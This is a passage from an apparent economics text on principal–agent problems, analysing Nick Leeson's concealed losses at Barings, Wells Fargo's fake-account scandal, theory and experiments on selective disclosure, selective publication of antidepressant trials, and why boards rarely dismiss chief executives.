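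Leeson could do this because he ran both the trading and the "back office" in Singapore. Normally traders make the deals, and a separate back office settles them by confirming, paying for and recording them. A back office that answers to somebody else will notice a trade that nobody authorised. Leeson told his back-office staff to record trades that had never happened and reverse them the next morning, so that his bets seemed much smaller overnight. He also changed the prices of real trades so that Barings' official accounts made a profit and account 88888 took the matching loss.

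Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a lawsuit over the audits, describes another of his methods. In most months from February 1993, he used false entries to bring the account's balance to zero at the end of the month, then cancelled them a day later. The auditors assumed that an account with a zero balance had no outstanding bets, and the court thought this was reasonable.

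Leeson needed cash to keep his losing bets open, because a futures exchange demands a deposit, known as margin, and asks for more as losses mount. He got much of the money from London by saying that arbitrage tied up large deposits on two exchanges, or that clients in other time zones could not pay the same day.

The Board of Banking Supervision, a body attached to the Bank of England, investigated the collapse and published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) that July. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, presented the findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Barings' London office had sent the money without any independent check on why Leeson needed it. Barings' managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million as security, and they did not ask why.

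The hidden loss grew slowly at first and then very fast. These figures come from Clarke's statement and from the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the Board's report:

| Date | Total hidden loss |
|---|---|
| End of 1993 | More than £20 million |
| End of 1994 | More than £200 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |
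| After closing all the bets | £927 million |

Barings had capital of about £350 million, so it might have survived if somebody had found Leeson's losses at the end of 1994. Its draft accounts for that year showed a profit of £102 million before tax, but they left out £185 million that Leeson had lost during the year.

### Betting to keep the job

Suppose a trader is down 20 and will lose his job if he admits it. He can instead make a bet that will leave the loss at either 0 or 60, with equal chance. The average loss is then 30, so the bet costs the bank 10 on average, but it gives the trader an even chance of keeping a job he would otherwise lose. He does not much care whether the bad outcome is 60 or 600, because he would be dismissed either way.

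If the bet fails, he is down 60 and has the same reason to bet again. Suppose the next bet leaves him down 0 or 180, and the one after that 0 or 540. With up to three bets, he has a seven in eight chance of getting back to zero. This reduces his risk of losing the job from 100% to 12.5%, but raises the bank's average loss from 20 to 67.5.

This also undermines a bank's selection of traders. Seven out of eight such traders end up with nothing to hide, so their employer has no reason to suspect them. Brown and Steenbeek point out that a trader who keeps doubling his bets will usually show high and steady returns until disaster comes. He looks skilful, so a bank that promotes traders on their results may be promoting the ones who gamble.

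A bank could try to encourage confession by promising to be lenient. A trader with only one bet available will prefer to confess if the chance of being dismissed for it is below 50%, but with three bets available, that chance must be below 12.5%. However, a trader who can lose 20 and probably keep his job has less reason to avoid unauthorised bets.

Criminal penalties have a similar problem. Fear of prison may stop a trader from hiding his first loss, but once he has hidden it, a confession would expose him to prison as well as dismissal. He then has even more reason to carry on. (A Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years.)

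Leeson's trading looks much like this. Brown and Steenbeek found that in the last few months before the collapse, trading in Nikkei futures in Singapore increased after days when prices had moved against him, but not in the same way after days when they had moved in his favour. They found no significant pattern like this from July to October 1994, and only a weaker one after he had gone. These figures cover the whole market, so they can't identify who was trading. The bond futures that Leeson also traded did not show the pattern. Daily records of his own positions are better evidence. They show that in his final month he added to his bets as his losses grew, and made only modest sales when he was ahead.

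It is harder to show that Leeson did this to save his job. The Board could not determine his motives, and he declined to co-operate with its inquiry. Brown and Steenbeek cite psychological research showing that people take bigger risks to escape a loss than to secure a gain, so some traders might gamble even if nobody would dismiss them. Leeson gives another explanation in the extracts from his memoir printed as *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*. He describes winning back a large loss in July 1993, feeling sure that he would never go through such tension again, and using the account once more on the Monday morning, and he writes that "it became an addiction".

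Leeson also did more than he needed to do to keep his job. According to Brown and Steenbeek, during 1993 he mainly used account 88888 to inflate his official profits, which gave him a reputation as a star. Fear for his job seems to better explain why he kept raising his bets once he had a large loss to hide than why he started.

### What Barings' managers could have seen

In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors examined the Singapore office and saw the main weakness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995), they warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands and a significant risk that he could override the controls. They recommended that he give up responsibility for the back office, but Barings did not act on this.

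Leeson may have been terrified of dismissal, but the same auditors were afraid that the bank would lose him. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* quotes their view that profits could be maintained if he stayed "as long as possible", and their worry that a competitor might hire him. They also accepted that he would have to keep taking an active part in the back office because it had so few experienced staff.

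His apparent profits explain why. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that his arbitrage at one point seemed to bring in over 60% of the revenue of Barings' derivatives business worldwide. Such large profits from a business with hardly any risk ought to have made his superiors suspicious. Instead, his boss in London called him a "turbo arbitrageur", and the chairman, Peter Baring, concluded that it was "not actually terribly difficult" to make money in securities.

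When managers did have questions, they sent them to Leeson, who had the most to hide. In the winter of 1994–95 the group treasurer wanted somebody to reconcile the loans to clients with the records. The Independent reported that Barings gave this task to Leeson and a regional operations director, and that another executive declined a request to go and supervise the back office. In January the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings about a $100 million shortfall in the margin on account 88888. The Independent also reported that the exchange complained it could not get a proper explanation because Leeson was away.

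Some of his superiors may have been hiding things too. Inspectors appointed by the Singapore government accused two senior managers, Peter Norris and James Bax, of playing down a £50 million discrepancy that outside auditors had found. Both denied it, but the inspectors were "unable to accept their denials", according to The Independent. Brown and Steenbeek mention a suggestion by the researchers Edward Kane and Kimberly DeTrask that management may even have known about the bets and let Leeson increase them as the only hope of avoiding disaster. Managers who did that would have been gambling with shareholders' money to save their own jobs. But there is little direct evidence that they knew, and Reuters (1995) reported that the inspectors' main verdict was "institutional incompetence".

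The court in the audit case found that giving one person control of trading and settlement was usual for small brokers in Singapore and increased the risk only slightly. But it was considering what an outside auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, when the office was still small. The court held that by the end of April 1994 the auditors' earlier negligence was no longer an effective cause of the losses, because Barings' managers should have investigated by then and were sending Leeson the money to continue. In a 1998 case about disqualifying a director, *In Re Barings Plc*, Mr Justice Jonathan Parker held that directors may delegate their work but must keep enough knowledge of the business to do their own duty.

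If somebody had stopped Leeson even as late as the end of January 1995, the loss would have been about a quarter of the final figure, and Barings could probably have absorbed it.

### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

Branch employees at Wells Fargo had daily sales targets, but none had anything like Leeson's power over bank records. The bank's retail division, the Community Bank, expected its staff to sell more products every year, including current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, often to customers who already had several. Wells Fargo's independent directors later investigated the results with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which carried out 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. Their findings are in the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

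The division's leaders knew many of the goals were out of reach, and referred to "50/50 plans" that they expected only half of the regions to meet. Frequent reports ranked managers by their sales, and some managers rang their branches several times a day to ask for the latest numbers. Every January, a campaign called Jump into January raised the daily targets. In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and write the number of sales.

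Some Wells Fargo employees met their sales goals by opening accounts in customers' names without asking them. Goals and bonuses also depended on how many of the new accounts had money in them, so some staff moved money in from the customer's other accounts, a practice known as simulated funding. The U.S. Department of Justice says staff also created false records and misused customers' identities.

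Regulators identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. These are upper estimates, because the bank's consultants identified the deposit accounts from transfer patterns without asking each customer. The deposit accounts dated from May 2011 to July 2015. In August 2017, after reviewing a longer period, the bank raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts.

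Bonuses do not seem to have been the main reason Wells Fargo employees broke the rules. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The directors found that employees who had broken the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses. Many believed they could lose their jobs for missing their sales goals, as some colleagues had.

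### Strong incentives on what is easy to count

Sales targets can do harm even when nobody lies. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs have several parts, and a principal can measure some of them better than others. An agent's time and attention are limited, so if the principal rewards the part it can measure, she will spend less time on the rest. On a fixed salary she might have done a reasonable amount of both, since people paid that way do not usually sit idle. If the unmeasured part is important enough, the principal may do best to pay a flat wage, even when it can measure the other part perfectly.

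Suppose a banker divides her day between selling accounts and finding out what customers need. An account that nobody needs is worth nothing to the bank, so let the bank's gain be the hours she spends on selling multiplied by the hours she spends on customers' needs. On a flat salary she works eight hours and splits them evenly, as her manager has asked, and the bank gains 4 × 4, or 16. The bank then offers a bonus for every account. She now works nine hours but spends them all on selling, so the bank gains 9 × 0, or nothing, even though she works longer. If the bank could measure both activities and reward them equally, she might split the nine hours evenly, and the bank would gain 4.5 × 4.5, or 20.25.

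Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank from 2007, had understood this problem years earlier. In 2004 she wrote to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that a bank that rewarded staff only for sales per day was "asking for trouble" and needed other measures to make sure the sales were good.

The bank also measured the share of new accounts into which customers put money. From 2010 district managers could lose part of their bonus if this funding rate fell below 85%, but managers had no reason to go far above the minimum. Pam Conboy, who ran the Arizona branches, told one of her managers to keep to a guideline of 87.5%, and reminded him of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Staff could also fake this measure through simulated funding. Adding a second measure does not help much if employees can fake it as easily as the first.

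### When honesty is the bigger risk

The banker in the example neglects her customers, but the accounts she opens are real. The threat of dismissal can give her a reason to open fake ones. Suppose her job is worth 100 to her. If she misses her goal, she has a 50% chance of losing it. If she fakes enough accounts to meet the goal, she has only a 5% chance of losing it, because the bank seldom detects fake accounts. Her expected loss is 50 if she is honest and 5 if she cheats, so she is better off cheating even if she would give up 40 to avoid it.

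A more valuable job gives the banker a stronger incentive to cheat. The shop manager in the earlier example could lose his job only by cheating, so higher pay gave him a reason to be honest, but the banker can also lose hers by being honest. If the job is worth 200, her expected loss is 100 if she is honest and 10 if she cheats, so the advantage of cheating grows from 45 to 90.

The bank could remove the advantage of cheating by detecting more than half of the cheats, or by adding a penalty of 900 to the loss of the job. Neither is easy, and it would be much simpler to dismiss fewer people for missing their goals. If the chance of dismissal for a missed goal were 20%, cheating would save the banker only 15, so she would not cheat if she valued honesty at 40.

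Nobody knows the real probabilities. The directors could not establish how many employees the bank had dismissed for missing sales goals, and fear of dismissal may have been more common than dismissal itself. High turnover also complicates the theory. Between 30% and 41% of the division's staff left in any twelve months in the five years to 2015, so the job can't have been worth very much to many of them. Two witnesses told the investigators that in about 2013 or 2014 the division's human resources staff gave instructions not to dismiss people for missing their goals. Reports of misconduct fell after 2013, as the theory would predict, but by then the bank was also raising its goals more slowly and watching its staff more closely.

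### What the board heard

The directors of Wells Fargo depended on the people they were supposed to supervise, much as Barings' managers depended on Leeson. The risk managers in the Community Bank answered mainly to Tolstedt. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer got much of his information from one of them, and had so little authority over Tolstedt's division that he could only try to persuade it to act.

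Managers first described sales practices to the board as a "noteworthy risk" in February 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had written about them. By early 2015 they said the risk had decreased. In May 2015 they told the board's risk committee that the Community Bank had dismissed 230 employees. The committee had asked for the total across the division, but the managers left it out. The division had dismissed 1,327 people for sales violations in 2014 alone. The figure of 230 may have been accurate for the cases it covered, but omitting the total misled the directors about as much as a false total would have.

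Tolstedt reported to the full board that October, and many directors thought she was playing down the problem. The investigators concluded that she and her risk officer had kept the number of dismissals from the board, probably because they wanted to handle the problem their own way. Her lawyers rejected the investigators' report, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal*. She had refused to be interviewed, on their advice. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a government examination of the bank, and a judge sentenced her to probation.

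The directors say, correctly, that they learned the full number of employees dismissed for sales violations, about 5,300 since the start of 2011, only from the bank's settlements with regulators in September 2016. But they had earlier warnings. In May 2016 the board's audit committee received accurate figures showing 2,287 dismissals for 2014 and 2015 together. By October 2015 the directors also had serious doubts about Tolstedt, but like many boards they were slow to push out a successful executive, and she stayed until July 2016.

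The directors admitted that they should have acted faster and demanded more detail, but they were judging themselves. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) thought that their report had failed to find the root causes, offer solutions or restore trust. Shareholders voted on the board two weeks after the report came out. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended removing all twelve continuing directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo*, 2017), but the shareholders re-elected them all.

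### Penalties and the limit on growth

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. The bank earned about $22 billion that year, so the settlement was roughly three days' profit. The bank also abolished its sales goals for branch staff, and in January 2017 it introduced bonuses based on customer service.

The executives lost much more in proportion. Stumpf resigned in October 2016, and the board took back or cancelled about $69 million of his pay. Tolstedt lost about $66 million. A company can therefore raise the penalty for misconduct well above the loss of a job, at least for people paid in shares that it can cancel, but branch employees have nothing comparable to forfeit.

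A larger settlement, of $3 billion, followed in February 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, unrealistic sales goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent. Mallin and Doom (2020), in *Wells Fargo agrees to $3 billion settlement over fake accounts*, give the period as 2002 to 2016. Prosecutors agreed to hold off criminal charges for three years if the bank met certain conditions. In return, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the bank admitted to creating false bank records and to identity theft. Of the $3 billion, $500 million was for investors whom the bank had harmed.

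The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, imposed the most unusual penalty. In February 2018 it ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. Unlike a fine, this limit cost Wells Fargo more the longer the bank took to reform. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025 but kept other requirements of the order in force at that time. The bank can now grow again, but it no longer has the branch sales goals that led to the false accounts.

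### Were these a few bad employees?

Wells Fargo's leaders long maintained that a small number of dishonest people were to blame. In November 2013 Stumpf asked how many employees the bank was dismissing for sales violations, and learned it was about 1% of the division's workforce a year. He and Tolstedt took this as good news, since it seemed to mean that 99% were behaving properly. Matthew Raphaelson, who ran the division's planning and finance, saw similar figures and wrote that it was "mind boggling to me it's so low". He thought it showed that the staff were more ethical than the general population, though he admitted he had no data to support this.

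The 1% included only the people the bank had caught. If it caught 5% of cheats a year, as in the example, then 20% of the staff were cheating. The true detection rate could have been much higher or lower, but 1% is a minimum and is little guide to how many of the other 99% cheated. It also covers only one year. Different people left each year, so the share who had ever cheated must have been larger.

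The timing of the misconduct is hard to explain as the work of a few bad employees. An internal memorandum in 2004 reported 63 cases of sales manipulation in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Allegations of misconduct then rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and the number per employee nearly tripled. Some of this rise may reflect more reporting rather than more misconduct, especially after the newspaper articles. But the funding rate, which does not depend on such reports, fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016 as the bank eased its goals and paid more attention to the problem. Simulated funding would have inflated the rate, so the real fall may have been steeper.

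The funding rate was also below average every January from 2008, during the sales campaign. Nearly all the witnesses agreed that the campaign had come to encourage bad behaviour, though customers may also have had less money after Christmas. Possible cases of simulated funding were most common in California and Arizona, where certain managers were known for extreme pressure, and it is unlikely that dishonest people had gathered in those two states by chance.

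The leaders were right that employees differ. Many people worked under the same goals without, as far as anyone knows, opening a false account. But the leaders wrongly treated the number of bad employees as fixed. In the example, everyone who values honesty at less than 45 will cheat when cheating saves a banker 45, and far fewer will when it saves her 15.

The same defence is more convincing for Barings. The governor of the Bank of England called Leeson a "rogue trader", and if small Singapore brokers commonly had one person run both trading and settlement, most of those people did not ruin their employers, so Leeson's character must have mattered a good deal. But his character does not explain how he lasted so long, because a suspicious manager in London could have found him out by asking what the money was for.

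Leeson mostly hid losses, although he also invented profits, while Wells Fargo staff mostly invented sales. Both banks judged people by figures those people supplied, but they needed different remedies. Barings could have saved itself by removing Leeson a month earlier. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people in five years and was still receiving 958 allegations a quarter in early 2016, because it gave their replacements sales goals too.

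## Experiments on selective disclosure

Wells Fargo's managers may not have said anything false when they told directors about 230 dismissals and left out the total. Selective disclosure means reporting the true facts that help the agent and leaving out the rest. It is safer for the agent than a false report because the principal can check every statement and find nothing wrong. In theory, though, it should not work on a principal who thinks about what is missing.

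### Why silence should give the agent away

Suppose an inspector rates the manager's shop from 1 to 5 and gives him the only copy of the report. All five ratings are equally likely. The manager can show the report to the owner or withhold it, but he cannot alter it, and he wants her to think as highly of the shop as possible.

If the owner assumes that a silent manager has an average shop, she will rate it 3. Managers with a 4 or a 5 then do better by showing their reports. Once she realises this, she knows that a silent manager has a 1, a 2 or a 3, which averages 2, so a manager with a 3 will show his report as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a manager with a 2 will also show his. Only a manager with a 1 has no reason to show his report, so the owner can work out his rating from his silence.

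Economists call this unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If he says a box has at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it has exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, but even a seller who has no competitors and will never see his customers again cannot mislead them by keeping quiet.

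Grossman asked whether the law should require sellers to disclose information or only forbid them to lie. In his model, a ban on lying is enough if outsiders can check the claims, as they can with the weight of a diamond. Patients can't verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, so they should treat him as if he had said nothing.

Grossman thought that a guarantee could replace direct proof of quality when nobody can verify it. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should be suspicious of a maker that offers less than full cover. Offering a guarantee is harder for the shop manager, whose profits depend partly on luck.

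Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an agent, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the agent's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom states two conditions for this, that communication is free and that the decision-maker can detect any withholding. The decision-maker must also draw the right conclusion from what she detects. If any of these three conditions fails, some agents can gain by withholding data.

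### Agents who may have nothing to show

Suppose the inspector visits only half of the shops, and the owner cannot find out which. A silent manager may now be hiding a bad report or may never have had one. Out of every ten managers, five have no report, and their shops average 3. If the manager with a score of 1 and the manager with a score of 2 also keep quiet, the average for the seven silent managers is (5 × 3 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.57.

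A manager with a 3 still does better by showing his report, but a manager with a 2 does not, so the unravelling stops there. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this idea to help explain why company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price without helping competitors. Investors cannot be sure that a silent manager has a forecast.

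The owner in this example is right on average, because she overrates the two managers who are hiding something by the same total amount as she underrates the five who are not. But she can't tell them apart, which matters when she is deciding whom to dismiss. Suppose a new manager would also average 3, and she would lose the equivalent of 0.5 by changing managers. She would dismiss anyone she knew to have a 1 or a 2, but she will keep a silent manager, because silent managers average 2.57 and replacing one would leave her with 2.5.

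More frequent inspections would help, but a manager with a 2 starts to show his report only when more than five shops in six are inspected. When nine in ten are inspected, silence is worth about 1.71, so only managers with a 1 gain by hiding their reports. The worst managers will gain something this way as long as the owner has any doubt that a report exists.

It would also help if honest managers could prove that they had no report, but proving that a document exists is much easier than proving that it doesn't. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds this difficulty in a family of models. In some of these models, the agent always has evidence, but the principal does not know how much. For example, an agent who shows three good customer reviews might have only three or might have thirty.

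### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that an agent may stay silent even when everybody knows he has the information, if disclosing it is expensive. For instance, a company that publishes the profits of a new product may attract competitors.

Suppose every shop has a report again, but showing it costs the manager the equivalent of 1.2 points. If the owner initially assumes that silent managers have an average score of 3, only managers with a 5 will show their reports, since a 4 is worth just 2.8 after the cost. The silent managers then average 2.5, so those with a 4 show their reports too. The remaining managers average 2. A manager with a 3 would get only 1.8 by showing his report, so he stays silent and the unravelling stops. If the cost were 0.4, the unravelling would continue until only managers with a 1 stayed silent.

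Such costs keep agents with middling results silent as well as those with bad ones, so the owner should be less suspicious of silence when disclosure is costly. But she may not know the cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines many of these models by treating every reason for silence as a cost that the agent knows and the owner does not. It also allows for agents who benefit from disclosure, and shows that uncertainty about the cost can lead agents to disclose bad news systematically.

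### What people make of silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the remaining assumption, that the principal draws the right conclusion, using a laboratory game in which the other two conditions held. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or leave the report blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

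Every receiver knew that the sender had a number and could show it for free. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the unravelling started but did not finish. If both sides had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would have withheld only 1s.

Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other, which helps show where the reasoning broke down. Senders' decisions to withhold were closely related to what they thought receivers would guess, and on average they were right about those guesses, so they were not withholding out of confusion. Many receivers, however, were not suspicious enough of a blank report. Both their guesses and their stated beliefs were too generous, so they were not just guessing carelessly.

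A sender can gain from silence even if not many receivers are trusting. Suppose the trusting half of receivers guess that a silent sender has a 3, while the other half correctly work out that he has a 1 or a 2 and guess 1.5. The average guess is 2.25, so a sender with a 2 is better off keeping quiet. The trusting half overestimate by 1.5 points on average. In this respect they are worse off than the owner in Dye's model, who can't identify the bad managers but knows how many there are likely to be.

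Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who learns the true number after each blank report will soon notice that it is usually low. Outside the laboratory, such feedback is rare and slow. A shop owner may never find out what was in a report that her manager threw away, and the withheld reports she does learn about tend to be the ones that ended in disaster.

We can't infer from a game played for small sums how often directors or voters make the same mistake, and experienced people may be more suspicious than these players were. But Wells Fargo's directors had asked for the total number of dismissals, so they knew it existed, and the managers could easily have supplied it. By Milgrom's reasoning, the directors should have assumed that the number was very bad.

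### Antidepressant trials that doctors did not see

Drug companies are not strictly doctors' agents, but doctors depend on them for much of the evidence about their drugs and can stop prescribing those that don't work. Researchers who suspect that unfavourable trials are going unreported usually can't count them. They can for American drugs, because a company seeking approval for a drug must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it intends to rely on. It must say in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and afterwards submit the results, including the raw data.

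For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each one. They classed a trial as questionable if its main result was not significant but several secondary results were, or if the trial had failed as a test.

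| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found 48 (94%) positive, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Their average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations (a unit based on how much patients differ from one another) in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's complete data, so the published figure was about a third too high. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

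A doctor who assumed that every unpublished trial had gone badly would have been right in 22 of the 23 cases. But as in Dye's model, the doctor could not tell whether anything had been withheld, since a drug with five published trials might have had only five. The FDA could tell because it had the full list of trials.

Selective disclosure is harder to detect in the 11 trials in the fourth column, because the company did publish something. A trial usually measures several outcomes, and some may look good by chance even if the main one does not. In these 11 articles, the main result was not significant, and the article presented a more favourable result as the main one. Nine left out the original main result. Milgrom's salesman, who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them, would have done the same. A reader needs to know that the trial took place and which main outcome the researchers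 chose beforehand.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit their disappointing results or journals had rejected them. Either would mislead doctors equally, but requiring companies to publish would help little if journals were rejecting the results. The drugs also did better than placebo in the complete data, so omitting the trials exaggerated a real benefit.

### What registration changed

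Medical journals and governments have since tried to give everyone a list of trials like the FDA's. In 2004 an international committee of journal editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months the next year. A 2007 American law made public registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

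Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same title, for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Fifteen trials were positive, and all of them appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared openly as unsuccessful, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the 2022 study's count. Exaggeration of the average benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and there was practically none for the two newest drugs.

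Most of the remaining problem came from one drug, vilazodone. Its maker had run seven trials before the FDA approved it in 2011. Two succeeded and appeared in journals. The other five failed and were never published. A doctor who searched the journals would have found only successful trials. The published advantage over placebo was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data. But much of this gap depends on which doses one counts. When Turner and colleagues restricted the comparison to doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the exaggeration fell to nearly zero, both for vilazodone and for the four drugs together.

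Registration probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the evidence is only a comparison of earlier and later drugs. Lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants were putting pressure on companies at the same time, and four drugs are a small sample. Enforcement can't explain much of the improvement. By early 2022, companies and other sponsors had run up more than $5 billion in uncollected fines under the 2007 law, and many journals were still publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

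Some journals have gone further and adopted Registered Reports, in which they decide whether to publish a study before anyone has the results. By late 2021 more than 300 journals in various fields offered this, though few major medical journals did. This format keeps journals from favoring studies with good results, and a researcher whose article has already been accepted has much less reason to hide a disappointing result.

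### Which duties to disclose work

The obvious remedy for selective disclosure is to require the agent to disclose everything. This works if the principal can tell when something is missing, but then she could often protect herself without the requirement by assuming the worst about whatever the agent withheld. The requirement is most useful to principals who would not assume the worst on their own, like many of the receivers in the experiment.

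When the principal cannot tell whether an agent is withholding information, the duty to disclose depends on penalties for omissions discovered later. Dye (2015) studied sellers who must pay damages if a buyer discovers that they withheld an estimate of the asset's value, and found that heavier damages can affect disclosure in surprising ways. The example of the inspector's reports suggests one reason why such a duty is hard to enforce fully. Suppose again that half the managers have a report, and that the expected penalty for hiding one is 1 point. A manager with a 2 gains only 0.57 by hiding his report, which is less than the penalty, so he discloses it. But when managers with a 2 disclose, the average among the silent managers rises to 2.67, so a manager with a 1 gains 1.67 by hiding his report, which is more than the penalty.

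The gain from hiding a report is greatest when everybody else obeys the rule. The owner would then believe that silent managers had no report and rate them 3, so a manager with a 1 could gain 2 points by hiding it. To deter him, the expected penalty has to be at least 2. If the owner discovers one hidden report in ten, the penalty has to be at least 20.

The principal would do better to get a list of the inspector's visits, so that she knows which managers have reports. She could then infer that a manager who withholds a report is hiding a bad one, even without a penalty. Registering a trial before it starts has the same effect. If the agent can wait for the results, he will register only the successes. The registration should also name the main outcome, or he can switch to one with better results, and somebody has to compare the registry with what he eventually reports. A company can still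 run a small unregistered study first and go ahead with the trial only if the result is promising.

An incomplete report is easier to spot when such a list exists. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers asked the FDA for everything it could release on trials of six antidepressants. The files left out the average improvement in patients' scores for nine trials in which the drug had not done significantly better than placebo. Because the researchers knew about these trials, they could look for the missing figures elsewhere, and they found four on a company's website.

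If no list is possible, the principal can require a regular statement even when there is nothing to report. A manager who has to sign "I have received no inspection report" every month can't hide one just by keeping quiet, and would have to lie, as Leeson did at Barings. The owner is no more likely to find out, but if she does, he can't say that he forgot or that nobody asked. Courts also usually punish a false statement more readily than an omission.

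A duty to disclose can also discourage agents from finding things out, a problem that Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed in 1985. Suppose managers can choose whether to be inspected, and a strictly enforced rule makes them show any report they get. The owner then knows that a manager without a report isn't hiding one, and estimates his rating at 3. An inspection would also give him 3 on average, so he will not choose one if there is any fee. Without the rule, he could show a good rating and hide a bad one, so he would want the inspection. If it were free, every manager would have one, the owner would know this, and the unravelling would begin again.

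*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reaches a related conclusion for agents who have to pay for their evidence. Letting the principal see how thoroughly the agents looked does harm, because it allows them to commit to learning less. One way around the problem is to require the test as well as the report, as the FDA does when it makes companies run trials before it will approve a new drug. Once the drug is approved, the company has less reason to run another trial that might go badly.

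## Chief executives and the boards that can dismiss them

A principal who knows exactly how badly an agent is doing may still keep him, because replacing him would leave the principal worse off. Boards of directors often face this choice with chief executives. Shareholders own a company but are usually too numerous to run it, so they elect a board as their agent. The board in turn is the chief executive's principal, since it hires her, sets her pay and can dismiss her.

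In practice, a chief executive has a good deal of influence over the directors who can dismiss her. She often helps choose new directors, and she and her staff supply most of what the board knows about the company, as managers did at Wells Fargo.

### The cost of a replacement

Suppose a successor would earn the company 5 million more a year than the present chief executive, who would otherwise stay for six more years. Replacing her would gain the company 30 million before discounting, but severance pay, search fees and disruption would cost 40 million. A board that weighs only these two sums will keep her.

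The board will also keep the chief executive at any shortfall up to 40/6, or about 6.7 a year, so she can safely underperform by that much even if every director knows it. In the notation of the shop example, p is zero because the board is certain to find out but will not act, so higher pay would not make her work harder either.

A chief executive becomes safer from dismissal as she nears retirement. With two years left, she can fall short by 20 a year and keep her job, because the board would rather wait for her to retire than pay 40 to dismiss her early.

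The chief executive would not believe a threat to dismiss her for a shortfall of 3, because carrying it out would gain the company 18 and cost it 40. The shop manager would likewise not believe the owner's threat if all candidates were alike. A company that often changed its chief executive might earn a reputation for toughness, but most companies change theirs too rarely to earn one.

The board is even more patient because profits depend partly on luck. If only a quarter of a bad year's shortfall usually reflects the chief executive's ability, the board should replace her after one bad year only if profits fell short by more than about 27.

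### Why boards dismiss so few

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated how much of boards' patience with chief executives benefits shareholders. He found that large American companies dismissed about 2% of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, he identified dismissals by reading the *Wall Street Journal*'s stories about each departure. Where these were unclear, he applied set rules based on criteria such as whether the executive had left because of ill health or for another job.

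A dismissal rate of 2% could mean that boards are lax or that nearly all chief executives are good. Taylor therefore built a model of a board that is unsure of its chief executive's ability. Each year the board revises its estimate of that ability, using the company's profits and other signs such as market share and new projects. It replaces the chief executive when the expected gain from hiring a newcomer of unknown ability exceeds the cost of the change. Taylor then estimated how large this cost must be for the model to match the real record of profits and dismissals, a method economists call structural estimation.

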